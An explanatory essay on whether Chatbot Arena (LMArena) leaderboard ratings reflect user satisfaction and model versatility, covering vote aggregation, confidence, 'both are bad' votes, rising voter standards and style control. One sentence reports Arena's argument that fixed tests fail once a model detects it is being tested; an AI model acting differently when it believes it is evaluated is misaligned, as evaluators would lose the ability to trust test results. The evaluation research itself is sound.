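# Do chatbot arena ratings reflect user satisfaction and model versatility?

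## What chatbot arenas measure, and the claims made for them

A chatbot arena is a website where people compare AI chatbots. A visitor types a request (the prompt), two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site's operator turns the votes into a score for each model and publishes the scores as a ranked list, or leaderboard. The models are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to write replies to prompts.

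The best-known site of this kind opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later took the name LMArena, and became Arena in January 2026. The technology news site The Next Web (2026) describes its leaderboard as the "de facto scorecard" for the most advanced models. Voters report only which of two answers was better, but many readers take a high place on the leaderboard to mean that people are satisfied with a model and that the model is good at many things.

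### One battle, from prompt to reveal

A single comparison on Arena is called a battle. Suppose the owner of a small café wants a summary of an espresso machine lease before she signs it. She opens Arena, pastes the contract into an empty text box and asks what she is committing herself to. The founders left the box empty because, as *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out their method, explains, letting users choose their own prompts brings in more varied requests that are closer to real use. Arena's software then picks two models, hides their names and shows her both summaries side by side.

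A user can vote for either model's response or choose "tie" or "both are bad". A user who can't decide can ask a follow-up question, and the same two models keep answering until the user votes. In the site's early data, up to January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns (a turn is one prompt and its reply), so at least 70% ended after the first exchange.

The site reveals the models' names once a visitor votes. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains that the site draws new models if she then enters another prompt. Anonymity is meant to keep brand loyalty from influencing the result, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the rankings. Visitors can also compare two named models of their choice or chat with a single one, but neither affects the leaderboard. In 2024 the founders also used a keyword filter to discard conversations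 containing the name of a model or its maker, because a model that states its name is no longer anonymous.

The café owner never gives an answer a mark out of ten. Chiang and colleagues reasoned that it is difficult to hold a large crowd of strangers to one marking scheme, whereas each of them can say which of two answers is better. Only the "both are bad" vote judges the answers against something other than each other.

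Arena gives voters little guidance on what "better" means. On its help page about battles, Arena asks which response they prefer, while in *How It Works* it asks them to decide "which answer best fits your needs". The café owner could answer these two questions differently. The procedure does not require her to check either summary against the lease, and it gives her no way to report a year later how the lease turned out.

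### Why arenas arose

Before arenas appeared, and for some time afterwards, the most common way to compare language models was the static benchmark, a fixed list of questions with known answers, often multiple-choice, that a computer can mark. These tests are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them. But developers train models on text from the internet, where the questions and answers of well-known tests also end up, so a model may score well because its training data contained the answers. Researchers call this problem contamination, and it grows with time.

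Chiang and colleagues also objected that closed questions capture little of how people use chatbots, which would be true even if no test ever leaked. People use them to draft letters, talk through plans and explain documents, often over several exchanges. A single correct answer is hard to establish for many complex tasks and impossible for some.

The Chatbot Arena paper sorts tests by whether their questions are fixed or fresh, and whether they score answers against a key or by human preference. A multiple-choice exam such as MMLU has fixed questions and an answer key. Weekly programming contests have fresh questions and an answer key. MT-Bench, an earlier test, has fixed, open-ended questions and uses a language model to approximate human preferences. An arena has fresh questions and uses the preferences of the people who asked them.

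The classification shows that arenas changed two things at once, for separate reasons. Fresh prompts deal with contamination, and programming contests use them while keeping an answer key. Replacing the key with votes allows for open-ended questions, but a factual mistake then lowers a model's score only if voters notice it and mind it.

In October 2026 Arena also argued that fixed tests fail once a model detects that it is being tested, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). A prompt from someone with a real task presumably gives a model fewer such clues than an exam question does.

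### From a Berkeley project to a company

The site began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, under LMSYS, which also released some early open chatbots. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on more than 50 models. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already working with the researchers to put new models on the site.

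In April 2025, Berkeley postdoctoral researchers Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang turned the project into a company with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the data company Databricks. In its announcement, the company said that it had not fully worked out a business model, but that AI companies wanted neutral and reliable evaluation. It began selling evaluation in September 2025 through AI Evaluations, a paid service for "enterprises, model labs, and developers". Customers receive analyses of how models perform with the site's users.

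LMArena has grown quickly since then. When it announced a $150 million investment in January 2026, it reported 50 million votes since May 2025, on images, video, search and web pages as well as text. By June it reported 82 million votes in total, 700 million conversations and annualized revenue of $100 million, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. In October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena said it then had tens of millions of visitors a month.

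The text leaderboard, which is what people usually mean by a model's Arena rating, is based on fewer votes. On 22 November 2026, it listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, seven ahead of the next model. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

The developers whose models Arena ranks are also among its customers. They receive some of the voters' feedback and test unreleased models on the site under codenames, so the leaderboard now influences the models it ranks. Arena acknowledges this and presents it as a benefit to the public, saying that community feedback helps decide which models move forward. This influence does not by itself make the ratings wrong, and developers who use the results to choose between versions of a product have a reason to want accurate ratings.

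### The two claims

The claim about satisfaction comes from the founders. When Chiang, Zheng and colleagues presented *Chatbot Arena* at a machine-learning conference in 2024, they listed better evaluation of language models as the goal on their slides and wrote beneath it, "the ultimate end-to-end metric: human satisfaction". An end-to-end metric judges a system's final result, whatever happens inside the system.

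The line can be read modestly, as a statement of what evaluation should aim at in the long run rather than a claim that votes already measure satisfaction. The founders are also more careful in their paper than on the slides, and refer throughout to human preferences. But the line appears in a presentation of a voting site, next to a count of 1.5 million votes, and a reader could hardly avoid connecting the two. The worked example on the same slides makes the connection easy. A voter sees that one answer has misinterpreted the question and votes for the other, which is correct and well organised, so the answer the voter prefers is also the one that serves the voter's interest.

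The claim about versatility comes from the leaderboard page. In October 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) described its list as a ranking of models "on their versatility, linguistic precision, and cultural context". LMArena's *Text Arena* (2026) still used this wording on 12 January 2026. By November the company had replaced it with a narrower question, "Which model is the best at everyday chat?"

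The older claim is still worth testing because the argument behind it is still being made. Chiang and colleagues wrote that users' prompts are diverse enough to cover a wide range of uses, and LMArena later said it had designed its anonymous battles to reflect "diverse, real-world use cases". If that is right, a model can hardly reach the top of the rankings by being good at only one thing.

Angelopoulos, the chief executive, made a stronger claim than either in January 2026. He said that measuring "the real utility of AI" requires putting it in the hands of real users, and that the company does this, as Mexico Business News' *LMArena Hits US$1.7 Billion Valuation After Series A Round* (2026) reports. Utility is more than satisfaction, because a person can be satisfied with a product that does them no good.

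### Preference, satisfaction, helpfulness and versatility

A more detailed version of the café owner's battle shows how these concepts can differ. Her contract runs for three years and renews for a fourth unless she gives notice at least 90 days before the end. Summary A states this correctly, but in a cramped list that repeats much of the contract's jargon. Summary B is written in clear, friendly prose but wrongly gives the notice period as 30 days. She votes for B, although neither summary explains what it would cost her to leave early, which is what she most wanted to know.

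*Preference* is the choice of one answer over another shown beside it. The café owner's vote is sincere, and it shows that she preferred B to A on this prompt, after one reading. It doesn't measure how good either summary was, because she could have voted the same way if A had been even worse or if both had been excellent.

*User satisfaction* is how well a product meets a person's expectations in their own use of it, as they report it or as their behaviour suggests. The café owner is satisfied with neither summary, since both leave out the cost of leaving early. She could have pressed "both are bad", but one summary read better than the other, and a person who has just noticed a difference may well report it. Satisfaction also usually concerns a product over some period of use, including its price, its speed and how often it fails, and a voter on Arena doesn't experience these as a paying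 customer does.

*Helpfulness* is how much an answer benefits the user's actual goal, whether or not the user notices. The café owner relies on summary B and gives notice 45 days before the end of the term, which is too late, so she has to pay for a fourth year. Summary A, which she rejected, would have saved her the money. Her vote accurately reported her preference but was a poor guide to which summary served her interest. When she voted, she could have discovered this only by reading the contract herself, which she had hoped to avoid.

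*Versatility* means good performance across many kinds of task, so a single battle cannot show it. It can refer to a high average across tasks or to even performance across them, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, a model that scores 95 out of 100 at writing, 95 at programming and 50 at explaining contracts would average 80, while a model that scores 78 at all three would have a lower average but a more even profile. Somebody who wants a single assistant for everything might reasonably choose either. The café owner, who needs help with contracts, would be better served by the even one, even though its average is lower.

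### What has to hold between a vote and a benefit

Anyone who reads an Arena rating as a statement about users makes several inferences in a row, usually without spelling them out.

The first inference is from the votes to the rating. Arena pools battles using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and calculates the chance that one beats another from the difference in their strengths. The café owner's vote on a lease counts towards the same overall rating as a student's vote on a poem. Treating that rating as a general order of merit therefore assumes that votes from different people about different prompts belong on one scale.

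Inferring user satisfaction from the rating requires further assumptions. The people who vote on Arena and the prompts they type must resemble a product's users and their prompts. Preferences formed while comparing two answers must last through ordinary use. Relative preferences must also indicate how satisfied users are, which they cannot always do. If every model on the leaderboard improved by the same amount, users would presumably be happier, but the ratings would not change because the differences between models would stay the same.

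Inferring benefit from satisfaction assumes that users can tell when an answer has helped them. This is plausible for a recipe or a joke, but less so for a contract, a diagnosis or a calculation, where people often ask because they cannot judge the matter themselves. If the café owner had been delighted with summary B, she would have stayed satisfied until her notice arrived too late.

An Arena rating could reflect versatility without reflecting user satisfaction, or the reverse, so each has to be inferred separately. For the rating to reflect versatility, the prompts on Arena must cover many kinds of task, without a few common kinds determining the result, and a serious weakness in any kind must noticeably lower the overall rating.

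Good evidence that ratings correlate with satisfaction, and that satisfaction correlates with benefit, would still not show that ratings correlate with benefit. Suppose the first two correlations are both 0.7 across models, on the usual scale from −1 to 1, which would count as strong in most social research. The correlation between ratings and benefit could then be anywhere from 0.7 × 0.7 − (1 − 0.7²) to 0.7 × 0.7 + (1 − 0.7²), or from −0.02 to 1. The models that people rate highest might also be the ones that help them most, or ratings and benefit might be unrelated. Finding out would require a study that measures benefit directly.

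## How votes become a rating, and what the rating leaves out

An Arena rating is a forecast of votes. If model A has the rating R_A and model B the rating R_B, the Bradley–Terry model puts the chance that a voter prefers A at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The formula uses only the difference between two models' ratings to predict how often voters will prefer one to the other. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives ten-to-one odds, or 91%. Small leads barely change the prediction, so Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead over the runner-up on the text leaderboard gives only 51.0%.

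### One number per model

Arena's software finds the ratings by maximum likelihood, which means it picks the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 battles, B beats C in 64 of 100, and A beats C in 70 of 100. Gaps of 100 points between A and B and between B and C would match the first two results exactly, but they would put A 200 points above C, and a model with that lead should win 76% of the time, not 70%. No set of three ratings reproduces all three results. The maximum-likelihood ratings have gaps of 83 points, which give A 62 expected wins over B and 72 over C. The total is 134, the number of battles A actually won. In a plain Bradley–Terry fit, each model's expected wins always add up to its actual wins.

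The site first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts two players' scores after every game. Chiang and colleagues replaced it with Bradley–Terry scores because they are better statistical estimates. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that a score updated after each game never settles on the models' true strengths, even where such strengths exist, while a score fitted to all the games together does.

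Arena compares some pairs of models far more often than others because it favours new and leading models when it draws a pair. Its software weights each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of drawing that pair, so that frequent matchups do not dominate the fit. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Style control adds terms to the equation to estimate ratings as if the two answers had the same length and formatting.

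Giving each model a single number is a strong assumption, because it means that A's results against B and B's results against C fix the forecast for A against C. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails most for closely related models. Based on the two models' results against other models, Llama 3 70B should have won 60.3% of its decisive votes (votes that pick a winner) against the smaller Llama 3 8B. It won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them. Votes between versions of a single model were as lopsided as Bradley–Terry would predict if the rating gap were 37% larger. The likely reason is that near-copies give nearly the same answer, so the few differences decide the vote, whereas a choice between two unlike answers depends more on taste.

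Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. The ratings are good enough for a reader who only wants the general order, though a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should look at the direct battles between the two.

### How firm the order is

Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each rating, a range calculated so that about 95 of 100 such ranges would contain the true value. In an example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which uses votes released in July 2025, OpenAI's o3 has a rating of 1,079 and an interval from 1,073 to 1,086. The intervals of the next five models all overlap o3's, including that of a model rated 12 points lower. Because of such overlaps, Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, running from the model's best possible rank to its worst. For the best, Arena counts as ahead only the rivals whose whole interval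 lies above the model's own. For the worst, it counts every rival whose interval extends above the bottom of the model's own.

Narrow leads take many votes to establish. If only direct battles between two models counted, distinguishing a 50.9% win rate from an even split would take roughly 13,000 decisive votes.

First place can therefore depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a ranking. They used an approximation to find the most influential votes, then refitted the ratings without them to check the result. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two replaced one version of GPT-4 with another in first place. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

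In both of the votes that decided first place, the eventual winner lost to low-ranked models, in 43rd and 45th place. Such upsets affect ratings unusually strongly because a model expected to win 91% of the time falls 0.91 of a win short of expectation when it loses, compared with 0.5 when it loses to an equally rated model.

Other arenas required more removals, but still few: 28 of 29,845 votes for images, 18 of 10,501 for web development and 61 of 24,469 for search. MT-Bench, which uses 80 prepared questions and expert judges, was much more robust, requiring the removal of 92 of its 3,355 human votes. Chatbot Arena was still sensitive when confidence intervals were used to define the ranks, as removing 29 votes was enough to change which models shared first place.

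These are worst cases, and votes would not go missing in such patterns by accident. When Huang, Shen and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. In the other arenas they tested, the leader kept its place in every trial. Using their worst-case method, they also found that removing 17 of 109,892 basketball results could change the top of an NBA ranking. The two-vote result mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically level. The text leaderboard now has more than nine million votes, which narrows the intervals, but more votes cannot make a lead of a few points matter to users.

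### How much better, and to whom

A vote records which answer won, but not by how much. Suppose model A scores 8 out of 10 on 64 of 100 prompts and 2 on the other 36, while model B scores 7 on all of them. If voters always choose the better answer, A will be rated 100 points above B, even though A's average score is 5.8 and B's is 7. B is the better choice for anyone who needs to avoid bad answers.

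It is just as easy to mistake a large rating lead for a large difference in quality. A model that was slightly better than its rival on every prompt would win every vote and have an enormous lead. Rating gaps measure how often people prefer a model, and we need other evidence to learn how much they prefer it.

Pooling the votes also hides how opinion is divided. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) illustrates this with six models, a to f, and two imaginary populations. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from a (best) to f (worst) and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, users hold ten different orders, all of which put f fourth. Every head-to-head comparison has the same result in both populations, so the ratings are the same too. But the three top-rated models include a personal favourite for every user in the second population, while they are the three that 40% of the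 first population like least.

### "Both are bad" as half a win

Voters often don't pick a winner. Between May 2023 and August 2024, 18.7% of votes in Arena's blind battles were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad", according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't include either outcome, so whoever fits the ratings must decide how to handle these votes.

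The common solution is to count both ties and "both bad" votes as half a win for each model. Chen and colleagues do this, as do *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which compares browser games built by AI, and *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which fits its ratings as Arena does. *CoArena* (2026), which describes an arena for AI agents, argues that a verdict that both results are unacceptable judges their quality and deserves its own label in the records, but counts as a tie in the rating because it expresses no preference between them.

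Counting a vote that rejects both answers as half a win for each model is defensible for ranking models, but it means that a battle between two superb answers and a battle between two useless ones can affect the ratings in exactly the same way. If a model is expected to win 64% of the time, half a win is less than its forecast, so a voter who rejects both answers slightly lowers the stronger model's rating and raises the weaker one's.

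In the *RSI Arena* experiment, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and visitors compared these chatbots with one another and with NVIDIA's own chatbot, built from the same model. In one set of 65 battles against the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's won 39 and lost 18, and voters chose no winner in the other eight. Counting those eight as half-wins gives NVIDIA's chatbot a score of 66% and a rating lead of 116 points on these battles alone, while leaving them out gives it 68% and a lead of 134.

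According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in March 2026 the company began turning 10% of chats with a single model into battles between two randomly drawn models. Since 12 May it has counted the results in its ratings, but only the votes that pick a winner. These votes make the ratings more precise, but they don't show whether users found either answer good enough.

### Equal gaps, unequal contentment

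In Chen and colleagues' simple model of a battle, the voter perceives some quality in each answer, q_A and q_B, and has a minimum acceptable quality, r. If both answers fall short, so that max(q_A, q_B) < r, the voter rejects both. Otherwise the voter chooses the better one.

A voter can choose a winner just by comparing the two responses on the screen, but rejecting both means comparing them with a remembered standard. Psychologists call these relative and absolute judgments, and have found relative ones to be more stable.

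A rating can leave out a lot, as two hypothetical pairs of models show. W is compared with X a hundred times, and Y with Z a hundred times.

| Per 100 battles | W against X | Y against Z |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model preferred | 62 | 44 |
| Weaker model preferred | 34 | 16 |
| "Both are bad" | 4 | 40 |
| Wins credited to the stronger model | 62 + 2 = 64 | 44 + 20 = 64 |
| Rating gap | 100 points | 100 points |
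| Voters who saw an acceptable answer | 96 | 60 |

The two rating gaps are identical, yet ten times as many voters rejected both models in the battles between Y and Z. The votes also limit the share of voters each model could have satisfied. W must have satisfied the 62 voters who chose it and may have satisfied some of the 34 who preferred X, so its share is between 62% and 96%. Y's share is between 44% and 60%, so even W's minimum is higher than Y's maximum. Dropping the rejections would give gaps of 104 and 176 points, which would make Y look stronger against Z but still wouldn't show that 40 voters wanted neither.

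These limits rest on the assumption that voters follow the threshold model when they use the "both are bad" button, and some surely don't. The café owner with the espresso machine lease was satisfied with neither summary but still voted for the one that read better. If many voters do the same, "both are bad" votes understate how often arena users don't get what they wanted.

### Unchanged models, harsher verdicts

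The absolute verdict depends on the voter's standard, so it can change while the models stay the same. Chen and colleagues tested this on Arena's public log, which included many fixed models. These were either dated releases that the developer promised not to change, such as gpt-4-0314, or models whose trained parameters anyone could download. The researchers took the 1,260,967 votes cast on 2,231 pairs of these models between May 2023 and August 2024, and compared verdicts on the same pair at different times.

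Voters became harsher over time, with the share of "both are bad" votes within the same pair of models rising by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. In 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast, it rose by 1.91 points a month. Most pairs met for only a few months, so this trend combines many overlapping periods. But the rise also appears without any modelling in the fourteen pairs that met at least fifty times in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose in every one of these pairs, and overall from 15.5% to 23.3%.

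Voters increasingly chose "both are bad" instead of naming a winner, while the share of ties stayed level. When they did name a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often throughout 2024 (its share changed by 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13), even as "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell in the first months, when there were few voters and few models. It was roughly stable from December 2023.

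Chen and colleagues checked whether the rise could have come from harder prompts, unannounced changes in how companies ran their models, or a redesign of the site. After they adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, the rise was still 1.63 points a month, and on easy English prompts with a single exchange it was 1.30. It was 1.16 for models whose answers stayed the same length, which suggests that nobody had changed their settings. Within the periods between changes to Arena's battle page, it ranged from 1.03 to 2.61, depending on how finely the researchers divided those periods. The log doesn't include the text of prompts or answers, so these checks could have missed a less obvious change in what people asked, but it would have to be large to explain the whole trend.

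That leaves the voters. Either the same people became more demanding, or more demanding people arrived. The log gives each voter an identifier derived from a network address, and 24,508 of these identifiers were active for at least a month. For the same identifier, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Where the same identifier judged the same pair more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points a month, although only 11,642 votes allow that comparison.

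Newcomers also became harsher. In each identifier's first recorded vote, the chance of a rejection rose by 1.25 points for every month later that the voter arrived. A newcomer in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject a given pair than a newcomer in May 2023. These people had no earlier votes on record, so their higher standards presumably came from using AI elsewhere.

A network address does not reliably identify one person, because people in an office or household may share an address and one person may vote from several. Some of the change "within the same voter" may therefore reflect different people voting from the same address. This weakens the claim that individuals grew more demanding. The claim that Arena's voters as a group did is less affected, because the evidence from newcomers does not depend on following anyone over time.

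The change seems to have been slow, since voters were no harsher just after a battle with a strong model. We can't tell from the log whether people raised their standards or read more closely and noticed more faults. Either would make the same answer less likely to please them, so the distinction matters little for satisfaction.

### Ratings as a record of satisfaction over time

The models on Arena improved a great deal during these sixteen months, but users rejected their answers about as often. Chen and colleagues calculate that a typical model in the battles of August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical model of May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Across all battles, "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. If users had become more satisfied as the models improved, we would expect that share to have fallen substantially.

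A steady rating doesn't show steady satisfaction either. Chatbot Arena anchored its scale by setting the score of one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114, as Huang, Shen and colleagues describe. That score would stay the same whatever voters came to think of Mixtral's answers. If an operator instead fixes the average score of all the models, an unchanged model's rating falls as its rivals improve. This happened in *RSI Arena* to NVIDIA's chatbot, which nobody had changed. Its rating with style control started at about 1,095 and fell by more than 30 points in a second round, after most of the agents had improved their own chatbots.

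Changing standards can also change the gaps between ratings, because of the half-win rule. Suppose the stronger model in a pair consistently wins 66.5% of decisive votes, the average in 2024, while the share of votes that name no winner rises from 30% to 44%, close to what happened that year. Ratings fitted only to the early votes would put the models 82 points apart, while ratings fitted only to the late votes would put them 65 points apart.

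"Both are bad" votes also need careful handling when used to follow satisfaction, because they can become more common even when a model has not changed. Among eighteen unchanged models with enough votes, rejections rose significantly for seventeen, and the average increase across all eighteen was 1.40 points a month. A company that watched only its own model would have concluded that the model was getting worse. Chen and colleagues removed most of this drift. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in pairs that did not include it and subtracted that from the verdicts on its own pairs. The average trend fell to +0.19 points a month, so the drift was largely common to all the models.

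Whether to subtract it depends on the question. A developer who suspects that an update has damaged a product needs the corrected figure. But satisfaction depends on expectations, and if these rise while the product stays the same, its users really are less satisfied. A measure of satisfaction should capture that drop, and the correction removes it. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both figures, and asking voters in every battle to pick a winner and then say separately whether each answer was acceptable.

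The evidence stops in August 2024 and comes from people who chose to visit a site for comparing chatbots. The average quality of the models rose almost in a straight line, so the data cannot separate the effect of better AI from the effect of anything else that grew over the same months. Users' standards may have kept rising since then, or levelled off as people became used to rapid improvement. The ratings can't be used to tell which happened, because the leaderboard would look much the same either way.

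## What wins a vote: correctness, length, format and tone

Whatever their standards, voters can judge only what they notice. They can quickly tell whether an answer is clear, covers what they asked and has a tone they like. Facts are harder to check, as the café owner's mistake about her notice period showed. A voter who asks for a computer program can see that the code is tidy and vote without running it. If she asks how to raise a problem with an employee, she won't know whether the advice was good until long after the vote.

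How much voters can check depends on the prompt. They can judge nearly everything that matters about a limerick by reading it. They can also quickly grade both answers to a puzzle they have already solved, though they are then testing the models rather than using them. They can only partly judge completeness, because they will notice if an answer skips one of their questions but not if it omits a risk they have never heard of.

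### Voters and people who check

The founders' own test is the best evidence that votes follow quality. Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, and one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. They gave the prompts and answers to Berkeley graduate students without naming the models, and asked these experts to check the facts carefully with a search engine or other outside sources. Each battle took the students three to five minutes.

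Voters agreed with the experts in 73% to 83% of battles, while the two experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the experts' disagreement to prompts with no single right answer, and most of the remaining gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

The agreement rates are high partly because GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles. Two people who each pick the same model eight or nine times in ten will often agree, even if they choose their exceptions at random. The table compares the actual rates with the agreement we would expect by chance from raters who favoured GPT-4-Turbo as often as these did. The chance figures are rough because they ignore ties.

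| | Llama-2-13B battles: agreed | By chance | GPT-3.5 battles: agreed | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 73% | 75% | 74% | 67% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 78% | 73% | 83% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 90% | 79% | 79% | 76% |

Voters agreed with the experts slightly less often than chance would predict in one comparison and 5 to 12 points more often in the other three. The experts agreed with each other only 4 and 11 points more often than chance would predict. With at most 160 battles per pair of models, each agreement rate has a margin of error of at least about seven points. The study is therefore weak evidence of whether voters judge individual battles well.

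A rating can put models in the right order even if some votes are wrong, however, and voters and experts agreed about which model was better. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, and the two experts did so 87% and 89% of the time. Voters preferred it to GPT-3.5 76% of the time, and the experts 83% and 89%. On the Arena scale, the votes put GPT-4-Turbo about 255 points above Llama-2-13B, which understates the gap of 330 to 370 points implied by the experts' verdicts.

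If careless voters miss errors at random, every model's results move towards 50%, but the better model still wins more often. The ranking is at risk only when many voters make the same mistake in favour of the same kind of answer. The founders' study was unlikely to reveal this problem because it matched a strong model with two much weaker ones. At the top of the leaderboard, where a few points separate the models, even a small error shared by many voters could decide which model ranks first.

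In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers and experts to compare answers with deliberate flaws. They found a "concerning bias" in how people rated the answers that contained factual errors.

### The reasons behind votes

Arena voters don't give reasons for their choices, so researchers have to infer them. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) took 18,319 Chatbot Arena votes on single exchanges in English, excluding ties. They asked the model GPT-4o to explain why the voter might have preferred the winning answer, then grouped the explanations. Most votes received two reasons. Clarity was a possible reason for 48% of votes, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29%, and conciseness and relevance for 15% each.

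The reasons varied with the subject. Voters cited accuracy most often in questions about sports and history, and engagement most often in creative writing. They hardly ever cited humour in computing. Overall, voters seem to have rewarded answers for saying more over twice as often as for saying less. When the researchers ranked the models using only the votes where conciseness was a reason, GPT-3.5 came first and GPT-4, the best model overall, came third.

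These reasons are GPT-4o's guesses about strangers' motives. To check them, the researchers showed 50 people battles and their outcomes and asked why the voter had chosen the winner. They could pick several reasons from a list, and more than 70% of the time their picks included GPT-4o's reason. That makes the guesses plausible, but the 50 people were guessing too, since they hadn't cast the votes. Voters may still have cared about accuracy in the other 71% of battles. Both answers may have been correct, or one may have contained an error that neither the voter nor GPT-4o noticed.

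### Style control, step by step

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini shared sixth place on the leaderboard with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although many people who had used Claude thought it should rank higher. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) suggested that length and formatting partly explained the ranking, and introduced style control to separate their effects from the rest of a model's performance.

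The method counts four features of each answer. One is its length in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. The others are its numbers of headers, list items and bold phrases, which chatbots produce with a simple markup language called markdown. For each feature, the software divides the difference between the two answers by their sum:

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

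Dividing by the sum of the two lengths makes the difference proportional. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 (20/1,020) when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 (20/60) when they are 40 and 20. The software then rescales these values so that one unit is one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical difference between two answers in a battle.

The rescaled differences, z₁ to z₄, go into the Bradley–Terry formula beside the models' strengths:

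P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄))

s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, and each g is a coefficient for how strongly voters favour that feature. Without the last four terms, this is the ordinary formula in different units (one unit of strength is about 174 rating points). The software estimates the strengths and the four coefficients together by maximum likelihood. When two answers have the same length and formatting, the last four terms are zero and only the strengths matter.

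The fit can separate a model from its style because a model's answers vary. If A beats B more often on prompts where A's answer is unusually long, the fit attributes part of A's success to length. LMSYS published these coefficients:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
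| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than the other style features. Between two equally strong models, an answer that is one unit longer should win e^0.249/(1 + e^0.249), or 56%, of votes. One unit of length adds 43 rating points, compared with about five for one unit of lists and about three for one unit of bold text. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of battles, a gap of 70 points, and A's answers are one unit longer on average. Style control would remove 43 of those points and leave A with a 27-point lead, so A would be predicted to win 54% of battles between equally long answers.

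The adjustment rearranged much of the leaderboard but not the top, where an OpenAI model stayed first and two experimental versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed second. GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to eleventh, and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from sixth to eighteenth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth, and the older Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first.

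This brought the ranking closer to what Claude's users had been saying, which probably helped the method gain acceptance. But that agreement doesn't show that style control removed only the effect of style.

Voters elsewhere also favour longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena built into the company's chat application, where users sometimes compare the model they are using with another chosen at random. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

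### What Arena adjusts for now

Style control was optional at first, but it has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues in *RSI Arena*. The ratings shown today are therefore adjusted for style unless the reader chooses otherwise. Arena still describes its system as a Bradley–Terry model with added features for style.

Arena doesn't always make the same adjustment. In August 2025, it returned its leaderboard for search-assisted models to the plain Bradley–Terry formula because it had noticed that style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, when it began counting votes from chats it had turned into battles, it added two terms unrelated to style. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to, perhaps because the new answer fitted better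 with the conversation so far.

In April 2025, Arena tested an extended version of style control that also counts emoji and classifies tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each model's tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them, 54% to 46%, probably because some people ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and dislike it when the chatbot declines.

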